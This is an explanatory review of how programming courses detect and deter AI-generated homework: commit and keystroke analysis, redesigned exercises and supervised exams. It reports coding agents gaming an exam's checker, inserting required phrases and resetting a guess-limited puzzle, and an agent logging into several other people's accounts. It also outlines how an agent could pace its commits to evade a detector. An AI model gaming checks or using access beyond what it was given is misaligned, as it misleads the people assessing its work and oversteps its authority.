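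A keystroke log is more detailed than a commit history. An extension in the student's editor records each insertion and deletion with its time, and usually whether the student typed the text, pasted it or accepted it as a suggestion, so a teacher can replay the whole session. A commit history contains only the versions that were committed, and students who commit by hand may do so only once, just before the deadline, leaving the teacher no earlier drafts to compare.

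Teachers mostly look for large blocks of code that appear at once, working times that seem too short for the exercise, and language features that the course hasn't taught. Each can have an innocent explanation, since a student may have written the program in another editor and pasted it in, solved the problem on paper first, or already known the feature from school.

### How Argus builds its score

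In a large C programming course at Purdue University, students work on a university server. When they type `make`, the usual command for compiling a program, the server also automatically runs hidden tests and commits their current code. Students know about this. In spring 2026 the server stored 381,748 commits for 7,769 submissions, or about 49 per submission. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches these histories for signs that a model wrote the code.

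Argus checks every commit for C features that the course doesn't teach and for style that departs from the course's conventions. One example is the keyword `inline`, which can avoid the overhead of a function call. Professional programmers and models trained on their code use it, but student exercises don't require it. Argus also looks for comments that name a model, because some students accidentally paste these along with the code.

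Each indicator adds points according to how often it occurs and how often the staff had seen it when they gave old assignments to current models. Argus then takes the count at the tenth percentile, near the bottom of the class, and subtracts it from everyone's. If that count is three, a student with eight occurrences is scored on five. An indicator also loses weight as more of the class shows it, so students aren't penalised for a feature that the assignment requires. But if most of a class used the same model, its habits would become normal and count for less.

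Argus also adds points for the timing of the work. It compares the time between a student's earliest commit and final submission with a threshold based on the length of a typical solution. It also looks for bursts, which are commits with at least 30 new lines that appeared at a rate of 15 or more a minute. A four-line loop on its own is too short to count as a burst, even if the student copied it.

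The total is called the H-score. Staff use it to decide whose history to read first, and course policy requires a person to review a case before anyone acts on it. Intermediate versions often contain more indicators than the final one. According to Racovan and colleagues, a score that stays high and then falls sharply just before the deadline usually means the student was removing code that looked suspicious.

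### Scores and exam marks at Purdue

Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on six spring semesters of the course, all with the same instructor and similar homework. The data cover 3,893 student-semesters (one student in one semester). The table gives the mean H-score and its correlation with marks in supervised written exams.

| Spring | Mean H-score | Correlation with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.161 (one exam only) |
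| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

In 2026 three staff members reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, along with anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. They judged each student independently and then met to agree, giving students the benefit of the doubt. They flagged 267 of the 584 students who had completed the first midterm exam, or 45.7 per cent. They had enough evidence to pursue all but four of the top 150. In those four cases, for example, the bursts came from text copied from the assignment description, or the student used untaught features consistently, as an experienced programmer would.

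The review took each reviewer about eight hours, with a median of a minute and a half per student. Borderline cases took five minutes or more, and reading a repository without the tool took more than ten minutes. The staff also ran MOSS, which found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years.

Flagged students averaged 61.9 per cent across the three exams, and the others averaged 73.5 per cent. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4 per cent, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4 per cent. The correlation between H-score and exam marks was −0.537, so the H-score accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in marks, which is a lot for a number calculated from homework files.

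### How far to trust the flags

Nobody knows directly which Purdue students used a model. The reviewers' decisions aren't an independent check on the score, because the reviewers worked down a list ranked by the score and looked at the indicators it had highlighted. A more informative test would remove the dates from some 2022 histories, mix them with those from 2026 and count how many of the old ones the reviewers flagged. Nearly all of those flags would be false positives. Racovan and colleagues did not review the older semesters by hand, so nobody knows the false-positive rate of the whole procedure.

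The low scores in 2020 and 2022 are the best evidence for Argus, since hardly any student then had a tool that could write a whole assignment. They suggest that ordinary students' code rarely contains many of the indicators. They are less reassuring about experienced students, who are too few to affect a class average much. In 2020, students with higher H-scores did slightly better on the midterm. The correlation is weak and comes from a single exam, but it is what one would expect if the indicators then picked out students who already knew more C than the course had taught. The reviewers sensibly make allowance for students who use untaught features consistently, but an agent may use them just as consistently.

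The exam results are good evidence that flagged students knew less C on average, but they don't show why. Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on models fail to develop the skill. Weaker students may also be more likely to use a model, in which case some or all of the gap existed before they used one. Adjusting for marks from an earlier course would help separate the two explanations, but the Purdue analysis doesn't do this. *Supporting CS1 Students in the Age of Generative AI*, which combines time spent on homework with sudden large changes to the code, makes a similar point about introductory courses, where instructors need to tell overuse of AI apart from low motivation and poor study habits.

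An exam mark can't confirm that an individual student was rightly flagged either. Half of the flagged students averaged above 65.9 per cent, so many of them must have done better than some classmates who weren't flagged.

### One task over ten semesters

A cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University set essentially the same programming task from autumn 2020 to spring 2025, for five semesters before ChatGPT came out and five after. Students had to find the most influential users in a Twitter data set with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the members of a network by their links. They received 60 lines of scaffold code and needed to add as few as 40. The course banned AI on individual projects. Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,066 submissions from 721 enrolments in *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*.

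The researchers had no commit histories or keystroke logs, so they compared each submission with the student's previous one, and the first with the scaffold code. They counted the changed lines and called this the edit distance. A student who adds 40 lines and submits once has a total edit distance of 40. A student who adds 90 lines, then changes 70 of them for a second submission and 50 for a third, has a total of 210, or an average of 70 per submission.

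Edit distances rose sharply from spring 2023, the first full semester after ChatGPT's release. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the median total edit distance rose by 500 per cent and the median average by 300 per cent. The paper also reports that the total rose almost tenfold and the average nearly tripled, presumably using means. The median number of submissions rose from two to three, and final programs became longer. Almost everyone got full marks throughout, except in autumn 2022, so the marks did not reflect these changes.

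Zhang and colleagues suspect that students were pasting in code from models, because a model asked to fix one part of the code tends to rewrite other parts too. The timing is consistent with this, but they do not know which students used a model. They have surveyed students about model use since spring 2023, but the course forbids it, so students have a reason to under-report it.

Their other main caveat is that solutions from earlier semesters may have circulated. This could explain why edit distances had been falling before ChatGPT, since a student with a finished solution can submit it once with few changes. Copying an old answer and generating a new one may therefore push edit distances in opposite directions, and a mixture of the two could leave a class average looking normal.

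Students with larger average edits on this task also scored slightly lower on their individual projects overall, but the correlation was only −0.16, and it existed before ChatGPT as well as after. This supports the caution about Purdue, where a sign of AI use may partly be a sign of struggling.

### Pasted, typed and retyped code

Keystroke logs ought to be better evidence, since they can distinguish pasting from typing, but students paste a lot even when generative AI is banned. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) compared two semesters of an introductory course at Utah State University, one that banned generative AI and one that allowed it and had staff question students about their code. Students pasted 61.0 per cent of characters under the ban and 68.1 per cent when AI was allowed. Time spent and the number of keystrokes did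 not change detectably.

"Paste" in that study means any single insertion of more than two characters, including editor suggestions that the student accepted. The figure of 61 per cent could therefore mean that many students ignored the ban, or that modern editors generate much of what people appear to type. Pasted starter code can also set off a plagiarism check. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a check on keystroke files flagged nearly every file for this reason.

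Very large insertions are stronger evidence. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, report that only 0.2 per cent of sessions in keystroke logs from a 2019 introductory course contained an insertion of more than 100 characters. They also analysed 219 sessions of programmers working on short laboratory tasks, 88 without AI and 131 with it. No public data set recorded people pasting in whole answers, so they simulated 150 such sessions, each with one or two big insertions early on and light editing afterwards. In the typical simulated session, the largest insertion supplied 82 per cent of the code, compared with 8 per cent in the typical real session, with or without AI.

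A classifier identified the simulated sessions almost perfectly and mistook only one of the 219 real sessions for wholesale pasting, but it often confused real sessions in which AI was used with those in which it wasn't. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that it did so well on the simulated sessions partly because the simulated students did exactly what it was built to detect. Still, the result shows that a coarse log, with a version saved every 15 to 45 seconds, can catch the crudest behaviour. People who work in another editor or return to work they did offline can produce the same pattern, so the researchers say that a flag should be used to start a conversation and never to decide a case.

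Students can avoid pasting by typing out an answer from a chat window. According to Tran and colleagues, an earlier analysis of one project in their course found that most students whose work the instructors rated highly suspicious had done this. They still stood out because they spent little active time and typed the program roughly from top to bottom. This finding is useful, but again it relies on the instructors' suspicion rather than confirmation of who wrote the code.

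Another approach is to check whether a submission fits the student's earlier work. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) tested this on repositories from university courses, measuring how often a program ranks a pair of files by the same student above a pair by different students. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.556 using only the finished code, and 0.752 after adding commit times, the size of changes and the distance from the deadline. Even then, the program would rank the wrong pair higher about a quarter of the time. A student who had used an agent since the first week would also match his or her own earlier record. Horváth considers that such models can help an instructor decide what to look at, but are not independent proof of authorship.

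### The work of pursuing a case

Finding a suspicious record takes much less time than acting on it. In *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026), 13 computer science instructors in the United States described what enforcement involves. One reads the code line by line and then steps through a replay of the student's session, which can last for hours. This instructor had managed to submit only a quarter of the cases. Another allows students to use AI, partly because even an expert has trouble convincing a misconduct panel that a model wrote something. A third forbids submitting generated code but calls the rule "an empty threat", because reporting students ranks low among the ways to improve a course.

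*Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (2024) gives a more encouraging figure of one to two hours per student. It covers 30 cases over three terms, and the student admitted cheating in every one. At that rate, the cases of the 267 students flagged at Purdue would take about 270 to 530 hours, after a review that took 24 hours. Fewer students might confess if the evidence were a burst of new lines instead of a matching file, and contested cases take longer. *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* reports that 10 to 15 per cent of students in one introductory course of about 350 were cited for misconduct, which is already 35 to 50 cases.

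Some instructors save time by marking down any feature the course hasn't taught, so they don't have to prove where it came from. One instructor whom Gu and colleagues interviewed deducted marks from about half the class on the first assignment for using a function that hadn't come up in lectures. The instructor had left the opportunity to use it as a trap. This rule misses students who tell the model what to avoid, and it punishes students who read ahead.

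Better displays could make logs easier to read. *Editrail* (Zhang, Jhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws a student's session as a timeline, marking pasted AI code in red, accepted completions in green and typed code that closely matches the model's answer in pink. Twelve people, mostly teaching assistants and tutors, answered questions about where the code in recorded sessions had come from. Their accuracy was 0.79 with the tool and 0.31 with only the code and the chat logs, though they were no faster. They often thought they had understood the chat logs when they hadn't. The recordings came from 20 volunteers who were allowed to use AI and had no reason to hide it. The twelve people who reviewed them also disagreed about what they saw. Some regarded a large generated block as productive work, while others saw a student avoiding the exercise.

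Such tools can record only what passes through them. *RECAP* (2026), a similar system, captured code changes from 41 students but chats from only 29, because the rest used AI outside the chat window it monitored.

### What students give up

A full keystroke log contains every false start, the hours when someone works and sometimes private conversations with a chatbot. Editrail's browser extension monitors students' use of ChatGPT, and Zhang, Jhou and colleagues acknowledge that this could capture activity unrelated to the course. Students can switch tracking off at any time, which protects their privacy but also lets them cheat unrecorded.

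North Carolina State University required students in an introductory Python course to install Provena, an extension that logs keystrokes and marks how each part of a program got into the file. Tran and colleagues, one of whom designed Provena, surveyed the class and analysed 73 responses. Only 22 per cent felt pressure from the recording, and 70 per cent would have happily kept using the tool if it had no bugs. Half worried that it might mistake their normal habits for cheating. One feared being flagged for getting the code right first time, and another for combining commands at random to see what worked, an ordinary way for beginners to learn. The students had heard little about how the tool worked, and the instructors did not use it to accuse anyone that semester, so a class that had seen accusations might have answered differently.

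The log can also help an honest student, because a record of two hours of failed attempts is a reasonable defence against a false accusation. Some of the students valued Provena for that reason. Committing the code at each compilation, as at Purdue, gives some of the same protection and records much less.

### Could an agent leave a normal record?

Coding agents often leave marks, such as configuration files or a line in a commit that credits the tool. Users can turn off the marks in commits, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), so their absence is weak evidence that no agent was used. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 181,555 commits from three cohorts of a course on designing user interfaces and found none that named an AI tool as co-author, although some students mentioned such tools elsewhere.

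No one seems to have published a test of an agent told to work like a student. Argus's published rules suggest that imitating a student wouldn't be difficult. An agent could write a 200-line program in ten steps of 20 lines, a few minutes apart, and no step would be large enough to count as a burst. The student could also stretch the work over an evening and tell the agent to use only features from the lecture notes. Even without such instructions, an agent that tests its code with `make` on Purdue's server would create a commit each time, so its failed attempts and corrections would appear in the history just as a student's do. The record is weaker still on a student's own laptop, because Git, the software that stores commits, lets users set commit dates and rewrite the history.

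Keystroke logs are harder to fake. An agent usually changes files directly, and Provena marks code edited outside the editor it monitors. A program could fake the typing, but models aren't yet very good at inventing these logs. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) found that editing sessions simulated by a model had more regular timing than real developers' sessions and rarely contained exploration or corrections. However, those simulations weren't designed to fool anyone, and a student needs only one plausible-looking log.

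Most students wouldn't need to fake the log. They could ask an agent for the program in stages, then type and run each stage themselves, and the log would correctly record that they typed every character. For the list-reversal loop, this takes less than a minute, about as long as it takes someone who already knows the answer.

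## Does changing the exercise help?

Many teachers still let students work at home but change the exercises. Some changes stop students from handing in a friend's program or a past solution, because the old answer no longer fits the question. Stopping students from using a code generator is much harder, because it writes a new answer to whatever question they give it.

### New exercises every year

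Replacing an exercise with a new one makes all the past solutions useless. This still helps with large projects, because an agent has no finished repository to copy. It helps much less with beginners' exercises, because current models can usually solve them without having seen them before.

The most detailed account of rewriting a task to stay ahead of models is Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which describes a hiring test he had to keep changing. Since early 2024, applicants for some engineering jobs at Anthropic have been given a take-home exercise in which they try to make a program for a simulated chip run faster, with AI tools allowed. Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human who had worked within the four-hour limit. Hume then revised the test to start from the point where that model began to struggle. The new version worked for several months, until Claude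 Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

Hume then wrote a different problem, based on some of his trickier work at Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 solved that too when he gave it longer to think. He attributes this to the model having plenty of relevant training data, because engineers working on many kinds of chip had struggled with the same difficulty. Nobody had published a solution to his exact problem, but the knowledge it required was public. A new exercise on linked lists gives a teacher much less protection, because far more has been published about them.

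University teachers have had similar experiences. At the July 2026 workshop, Akbar and colleagues recorded the case of a cybersecurity instructor whose problems had required real thought seven or eight months earlier, even with AI help. Models could now solve them, although the instructor had already raised the difficulty once. One facilitator thought an AI-resistant programming assignment might last a semester. The Ghent teachers estimated that a new assignment takes ten hours to write, which would be a lot of work for one semester's protection.

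### A different version for each student

Personalised exercises give each student different numbers or data. In the list-reversal exercise, one student might have to leave the first two elements in place and reverse the rest, while another leaves the first five. A program copied from a classmate would then fail the tests unless the student noticed which number to change.

Teachers were giving students different versions of an exercise well before ChatGPT. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (2022) describes MetaCTF, a set of 17 homework assignments in which each student receives a different program and must find its password. Copying a friend's password doesn't work, though the friend can still explain how to find one. Changing only the story around an exercise achieves less. *Evaluating Contextually Personalized Programming Exercises Created with Generative AI* (2024) found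 that practically identical code could solve many exercises with shallow personalisation.

Personalising assignments did not stop ChatGPT from completing them in one study. For *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, Alexei Kaltchenko and Gurnivaj Tiwana designed three assignments in Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. They derived each student's task from an identifier, hid the reference answers, and asked for result files and written reflections. They then imitated a student who makes almost no effort, giving ChatGPT the assignment, running the code it produced and pasting back any error message. The autograder accepted the final submission in all 150 sessions, 50 for each assignment.

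Fifty successes in fifty independent attempts mean the failure rate for that assignment is probably below 6 per cent. Kaltchenko and Tiwana tested only one student's version of each assignment, but changing the numbers is unlikely to make an assignment much harder. The assignment files contained the rules for turning an identifier into a task, so ChatGPT could follow them as easily as a student could. The autograder compared results with the expected ones and checked whether reflections were present or long enough, but neither check could show who had written the work.

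Earlier informal trials used real quantum computers, whose noisy results a model can't predict, but students only had to run the generated code and paste the results back for interpretation. Personalising an exercise still takes little work once a program can generate the versions and their answers, and it lets classmates discuss a method but not hand over a finished file.

### Diagrams and videos

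A teacher can replace the written instructions with a picture, so that students have no text to copy into a chatbot. For the list reversal, a diagram might show [1, 2, 3] entering a box labelled `f()` and [3, 2, 1] leaving it. Hiding the function's name matters because a model can often write a function from its name alone.

Cipriano, Alves and Denny (2024), in *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Words*, describe a Java course that used 72 diagrams in nine assignments and presented its main project as a video. They gave one diagram exercise to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, three times each, and neither produced a correct program. GPT-4's program was almost correct when it was given an equivalent written description. Most of the 56 students who answered a survey said they would be more likely to use a chatbot on written exercises than on diagram exercises, though most did not prefer the diagrams.

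Those results date from the first months in which the two chatbots could read images. Even then, GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, solved 96.7 per cent of a set of Parsons problems by its second attempt, according to *More Robots are Coming* (2023). In these problems students put shuffled lines of code in order, so the pictures were mostly text. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2024) found much more uneven results on drawings of trees and networks.

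In 2026, the systems that Lepp and Kaimre tested at Tartu still had trouble with pictures. Questions about shapes drawn by a program were the only exam questions on which any system scored zero, and one chatbot confused a black square with a red circle. But four of the five systems were free versions, and each had one attempt at a single screenshot, so a student with a better model and more attempts would probably do better. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) also lists many tools built to turn class diagrams, flowcharts and hand-drawn sketches into code.

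Students can also get round a picture by describing it. Anyone who works out that `f()` reverses a list can type that into a chatbot, though working it out has some value as practice. Several of the Java students said the diagrams made them stop and think. The videos were easier to get round. One student typed out a transcript, and another downloaded the automatic captions. The teacher also needs a written version for anyone who can't see the diagrams, and students can paste that into a chatbot.

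### Private code and invented languages

Participants in *ACM COMPUTE 2025 Best Practices Track Proceedings* (2025) suggested setting exercises on in-house tools that public AI systems haven't been trained on. A model can't have memorised a library that a department wrote last month. But students need the library's documentation to do the exercise, and a coding agent can read it too. The library also stops being private once a student uploads it.

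A much more unusual exercise can work for longer. After Opus 4.5 had solved his other problems, Hume wrote puzzles that use a tiny, made-up instruction set (the basic commands a chip understands). Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat it on the full set. Early applicants' scores also matched the quality of their past work. These results date from January 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

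Hume regretted that the new test no longer resembled the job. Invented languages are a bigger problem for a course, which has to teach Python or Java and can't spend much time on a language used only in the homework. An exercise in an invented language can still test whether students can reason about unfamiliar rules, and a teacher could use the same puzzle in a supervised room, where it wouldn't need to be too hard for a model.

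### Finding faults instead of writing code

Some teachers give students a faulty program, such as the loop that turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2], and ask them to explain the error and write a test that exposes it. This is realistic practice, since programmers increasingly check code that a model wrote, but a model can do this task too. Akbar and colleagues report that when one instructor asked for transcripts of students' evaluations, students had AI produce those as well.

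Another difficulty is that a current model's solution to a beginners' exercise often contains nothing to criticise. Some teachers suggested deliberately asking a model for bad code. The workshop's more practical suggestion was to move the criticism into class, as a debate or a whiteboard exercise. The long-term value of being able to read code is also disputed. One instructor who had designed a course on reading code stopped believing that students would need the skill after she spent a week having one model write programs and another review them, with no human reading any of the code.

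### The June 2026 exam trial

A teacher can also allow AI and test how well students use it. S. Anand does this in Tools in Data Science, a course in the online degree of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *Let AI Take Your Exams* (2026) describes a workshop he held for about a hundred students on 12 June 2026, where he gave a coding agent an online exam he had built that morning.

The exam had ten questions worth ten marks in total, on skills such as repairing faulty generated code, correcting false figures in a report and writing a test that exposes a bug. Each person got different data and could check an answer and try again. Anand gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, the link and told it to solve the exam. A student named Jaideep did much the same from another account. According to *How Codex Took the Exam*, which draws on logs of both runs, Anand's agent scored 9 and Jaideep's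 scored 10. Anand's agent lost a mark because an outside service that judged one answer rejected his access token. At standard prices, the two runs would have cost $2.66 and $2.21.

Codex first read the page's code, which included the rules for checking answers. It then wrote small programs to work out the answers, entered the results, pressed the check button and corrected any that failed. One question supplied 1,000 Python files, and all but one called functions that don't exist. Codex's first filter let some of the invalid files through. In Anand's run, Codex then compared the files line by line. They were all variants of one template, so the most common call at each position was the real one. Only one file had the most common call at every position.

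Another question required finding the shortest combination, from 21 prompt fragments, that would score well enough on four models. Codex first used the wrong scoring formula, then found the right one in the page's code and checked all of the roughly two million combinations, which is a small search for a computer.

The scores overstate how well the agents could do if the marking were hidden. For a question on repairing a prompt, Codex looked up the phrases the checker required and inserted them, which doesn't show that it could write a good prompt. In a network puzzle, Jaideep's agent used up its three guesses and then found a command that reset the game. Anand could block such tricks by marking on a server and allowing one attempt, but students would also lose the feedback. Both runs were slow, so a short time limit might have lowered the scores, unless the student ran several agents at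 once.

Anand's real exams give a better idea of how students use such tools. In *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?*, Anand reports that several students scored full marks in 15 minutes on a 45-minute exam in September 2025. He later tried all 13 questions originally set for the January 2026 term's exam, six of them new. ChatGPT answered five when he simply pasted them in, and four more, including a maze given as an image, when he also supplied files or the page's code. Two others needed some guidance, and Codex solved another in ten and a half minutes, partly by searching for existing solutions online.

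The last question asked students to collect tokens from classmates. Codex spent an hour on it and logged into several accounts, including one belonging to Anand's father, but failed. However, the question mainly measured cooperation, and only 132 of 430 students got it right.

Anand considered the exam too easy and added two more old questions, but the students found it hard. Only nine of the 430 students solved one question that ChatGPT had answered from a single paste. About 200 used the button for sending questions to ChatGPT no more than once, though they may have used AI in other ways. Scores were lower than before on eight of the nine reused questions. Anand blames pressure and panic over the first two questions. The marks probably reflected time management and willingness to use AI as much as knowledge of data science.

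### Brown's Agentic Studio

Larger projects give students more to decide, and some teachers now set projects that students couldn't finish without AI. In spring 2026 Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Michael Littman taught such a course, Agentic Studio, at Brown University. About 80 students applied for roughly 20 places, according to the university's account, *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026). All had taken at least one computer science course. The instructors wanted to find out what beginners need to know to build good software with agents, and the course's home page, *Agentic Studio*, describes it as a research project.

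The first project was Tetris, which students in another Brown course normally take more than a week to write. An agent can write it in seconds, so the instructors asked for a version in which the blocks rise from the bottom instead of falling. Anthropic's Claude made mistakes on this version, and one student said its program "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. One later project was a program that checks whether a student has met degree requirements. The instructors ran every student's program against every other student's tests, so students had to think about cases their own agent might have missed.

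Students handed in the transcripts of their AI sessions along with their programs. According to the course's *Syllabus and Policies*, programming, reflection journals, code reviews and discussion counted equally, and there were no exams. The instructors checked the transcripts for signs that students were trying to learn, "rather than just asking the agent to finish the assignment". Students who used AI to write their journals would get no credit for the course. That rule relies on the instructors recognising generated prose, which is easier when three professors teach about 20 people and talk to them twice a week.

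Few courses could copy this arrangement. Akbar and colleagues report that, in the workshop discussion on fairness, teachers who collected such records agreed that they did not grade them, because students leave things out. Others pointed out that an agent can invent a convincing account of how the work happened. One instructor who asked for videos instead found students using AI to write the scripts. Students who can afford better tools may also produce better projects and better records. Brown dealt with that by paying for a $20-a-month Claude plan for everyone, but technical problems and the plan's limits forced the instructors to cut some of the later work.

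In the instructors' first findings, reported in Brown's *For Visitors*, students generally adopted testing and design practices and valued reviewing one another's work. But most also worried that they didn't understand their own programs, and that students would learn less if introductory courses used agents. The course had no exam or comparison group, so it can't show what the students could have written unaided. It was a better test of whether they could direct and check an agent, which a traditional exercise doesn't measure.

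Fisler's next experiment, an introductory course in autumn 2026, keeps more of the old practice. Brown University says beginners in the course still write code by hand, use chat tools for the first two months and get agents only in the last month. Fisler argues that people learn what programs can do by building them.

Teachers elsewhere have tried smaller versions of the same idea. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a puzzle in which students recover a sentence from Morse code with no gaps between the letters. They may not write any code. Instead, they direct an AI tool, submit every exchange and explain where their intuition helped or misled it. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* describes a design from Rice University that was due for its first trial this autumn.

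### Credit for completion

Teachers can also keep the exercise unchanged and stop grading it for correctness. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, now gives students credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. He argues that marking for correctness encourages students to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty" (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*).

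If a programming course gave credit for any submission, a beginner whose loop stops one step too early would get the same credit as someone who handed in a perfect generated answer. Honest students would no longer lose marks for their mistakes, so they would have a reason to show them to the teacher, who could help. Copying from classmates would earn no more credit than an honest attempt. But a student who wanted credit without doing the work could still generate an answer, and the mark would show only that something was submitted. Borcherds himself calls this "not a very good system" and says he has no better one.

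Completion credit can also make a course easier to pass. If homework counts for 20 marks out of 100, a student who hands it all in needs only 30 of the other 80 marks to reach a pass mark of 50. A teacher can avoid this by giving homework very little weight, or by requiring a separate pass in the supervised part.

How much students practise then depends largely on why they are studying. At the July workshop, Akbar and colleagues recorded rough guesses from two teachers. Both guessed that one student in ten would study computing regardless of grades. One guessed that another 20 per cent were interested but needed grades and structure to keep going, and the other guessed 60 per cent. For those students, a deadline with a little credit may be enough to get them to attempt the exercise, especially if they expect someone to ask them about it later.

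## What do supervised exams add, and what do they cost?

Students take a supervised exam under observation, on paper or on a controlled computer, so teachers can again assume that the student wrote the answer. But supervision costs money, and exams leave out much of what a take-home exercise can test. Whether supervised exams are worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well homework marks still reflect skill.

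Jay Hamilton, a vice provost at Stanford, says in Weiner's *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies* (2026) that students' problem-set scores there have gone up while their final exam scores have dipped, but he gives no figures. In programming, *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports high, tightly clustered assignment scores in every cohort, including one from before generative AI. Students could resubmit until they passed every test. Final grades hardly changed either, so those students may have learnt as much as before, but their homework scores would have been just as high if they had learnt less.

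Students' scores can differ greatly between take-home and supervised exams. Morales (2026), in *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, reports that only two students scored within 10 per cent of their midterm score on the supervised final. This wasn't a programming course, and AI may not explain all of the difference because finals are often harder than midterms.

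### An Illinois course before and after ChatGPT

*Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI* (Chen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of supervised and unsupervised assessment in beginners' programming. It covers a University of Illinois Python course for students in non-technical subjects, with 550 students in autumn 2022 and 433 in spring 2023, when ChatGPT became widespread. The same instructor taught both semesters. Students did weekly homework on their own and took four exams in a supervised computer lab. In the week before each exam, they took an unsupervised quiz with almost the same structure.

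In spring the staff noticed students finishing homework remarkably fast. One had taken 17 seconds to read a question and produce seven lines of code. The researchers used software to pick out answers unlike the rest of the class's, read them, and settled on four markers of plagiarism:

- syntax that the course hadn't taught, such as reversing a list in one line with `[items[i] for i in range(len(items) - 1, -1, -1)]`
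- comments, which the course neither taught nor required
- `print` statements that the question didn't ask for
- code outside the requested function, usually a test call

An answer with any of these markers counted as plagiarised. The markers caught about 85 per cent of a set of answers the researchers had taken from ChatGPT and sites such as Chegg. Marked answers were about ten times as common on homework as in the supervised exams, where students had no access to either source, so roughly a tenth of the marked homework answers were probably the students' own. This is the share of marked answers that were wrongly marked, though Chen and colleagues call it a false positive rate of 10 per cent. They warn against using the markers to judge individual students.

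Plagiarism increased modestly from autumn to spring. In autumn, about a fifth of students had markers on at least a tenth of their homework answers, and in spring the share was higher at every level. The average student's proportion of marked answers rose by 0.43 standard deviations. Students already typically scored about 10 percentage points better on the unsupervised quizzes than on the exams that followed, and this advantage grew in spring.

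Students' cheating methods changed more than the amount of cheating. Marked answers from autumn more often contained extra `print` statements and test calls, which are typical of answers from Chegg and similar sites. Those from spring more often contained comments, which are typical of ChatGPT. Untaught syntax also became more common in spring, but the researchers found it about equally often in both sources, so its increase doesn't support the explanation that students switched from those sites to ChatGPT.

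To estimate the effect on learning, Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to each semester:

```
final exam = α + β × first exam − γ × share of homework answers with a marker
```

The first exam score is a proxy for the student's ability before most of the copying began. The estimate of γ was 47 points in autumn and 36 in spring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using the autumn figures, a student who scored 80 on the first exam would get about 77 on the final with no markers in their answers, and about 68 with markers in a fifth of them.

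The 47 points would apply to a student with markers on every answer, which hardly ever happened. The figure is probably also too high, because the markers miss some copied answers and the formula attributes all the harm to those they catch. The first exam also doesn't account for what happened afterwards. A student who got lost in week eight might have started copying because of it, and would have done badly on the final anyway. The same problem affects the negative correlation between suspicious homework and exam marks at Purdue.

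The results are more reassuring where students expect a supervised check on their homework. When Utah State allowed generative AI and had staff question students about their code, Fowles and colleagues found that average scores were about 2 per cent higher on the first exam than in two earlier autumns and changed little on the second, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* found no link between AI use and scores in the course with closed-book quizzes on students' own submissions, but it had data on only 14 students, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant.

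### What students admit

If students answer honestly, surveys measure cheating that markers can only suggest. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) is a pilot study that surveyed a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Of the 49 students who gave valid answers, 28 per cent admitted generating code for an assignment when the teacher didn't allow it.

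Fourteen people responded. If they all answered truthfully, the share of the class that cheated could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to 71 per cent, if all of them did. The pilot tested whether students would admit to cheating at all, and some did in the anonymous survey. Only one agreed to an interview. The respondents also thought it unfair to bring back paper exams or give exams more weight, and preferred more creative assignments.

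Harvard's student newspaper surveyed a recent graduating class, and a third admitted to using AI without permission. Apparently, 93 per cent of that use went undiscovered. These figures appear in Inside Higher Ed's *Leading through the AI chaos* (2026), an advertisement for a webinar sponsored by Honorlock, which sells exam monitoring. They cover all subjects, not just programming.

### Does using an agent reduce understanding?

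An experiment that randomly assigns tools can show whether AI use itself weakens understanding. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe in 50 minutes. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general syntax help, in snippets of up to five lines.

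The students then answered up to twelve questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Some were about which functions their program contained, and others were about what would happen if a particular line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and everyone used the limited chatbot for this.

Students with the agent finished faster and built more accurate websites, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did only slightly better at adding features, although they started from better code. After adjusting for the quality of that code, Balepur and colleagues found that these students did worse at this. That adjustment is less reliable than the direct comparison because the agent had improved the code.

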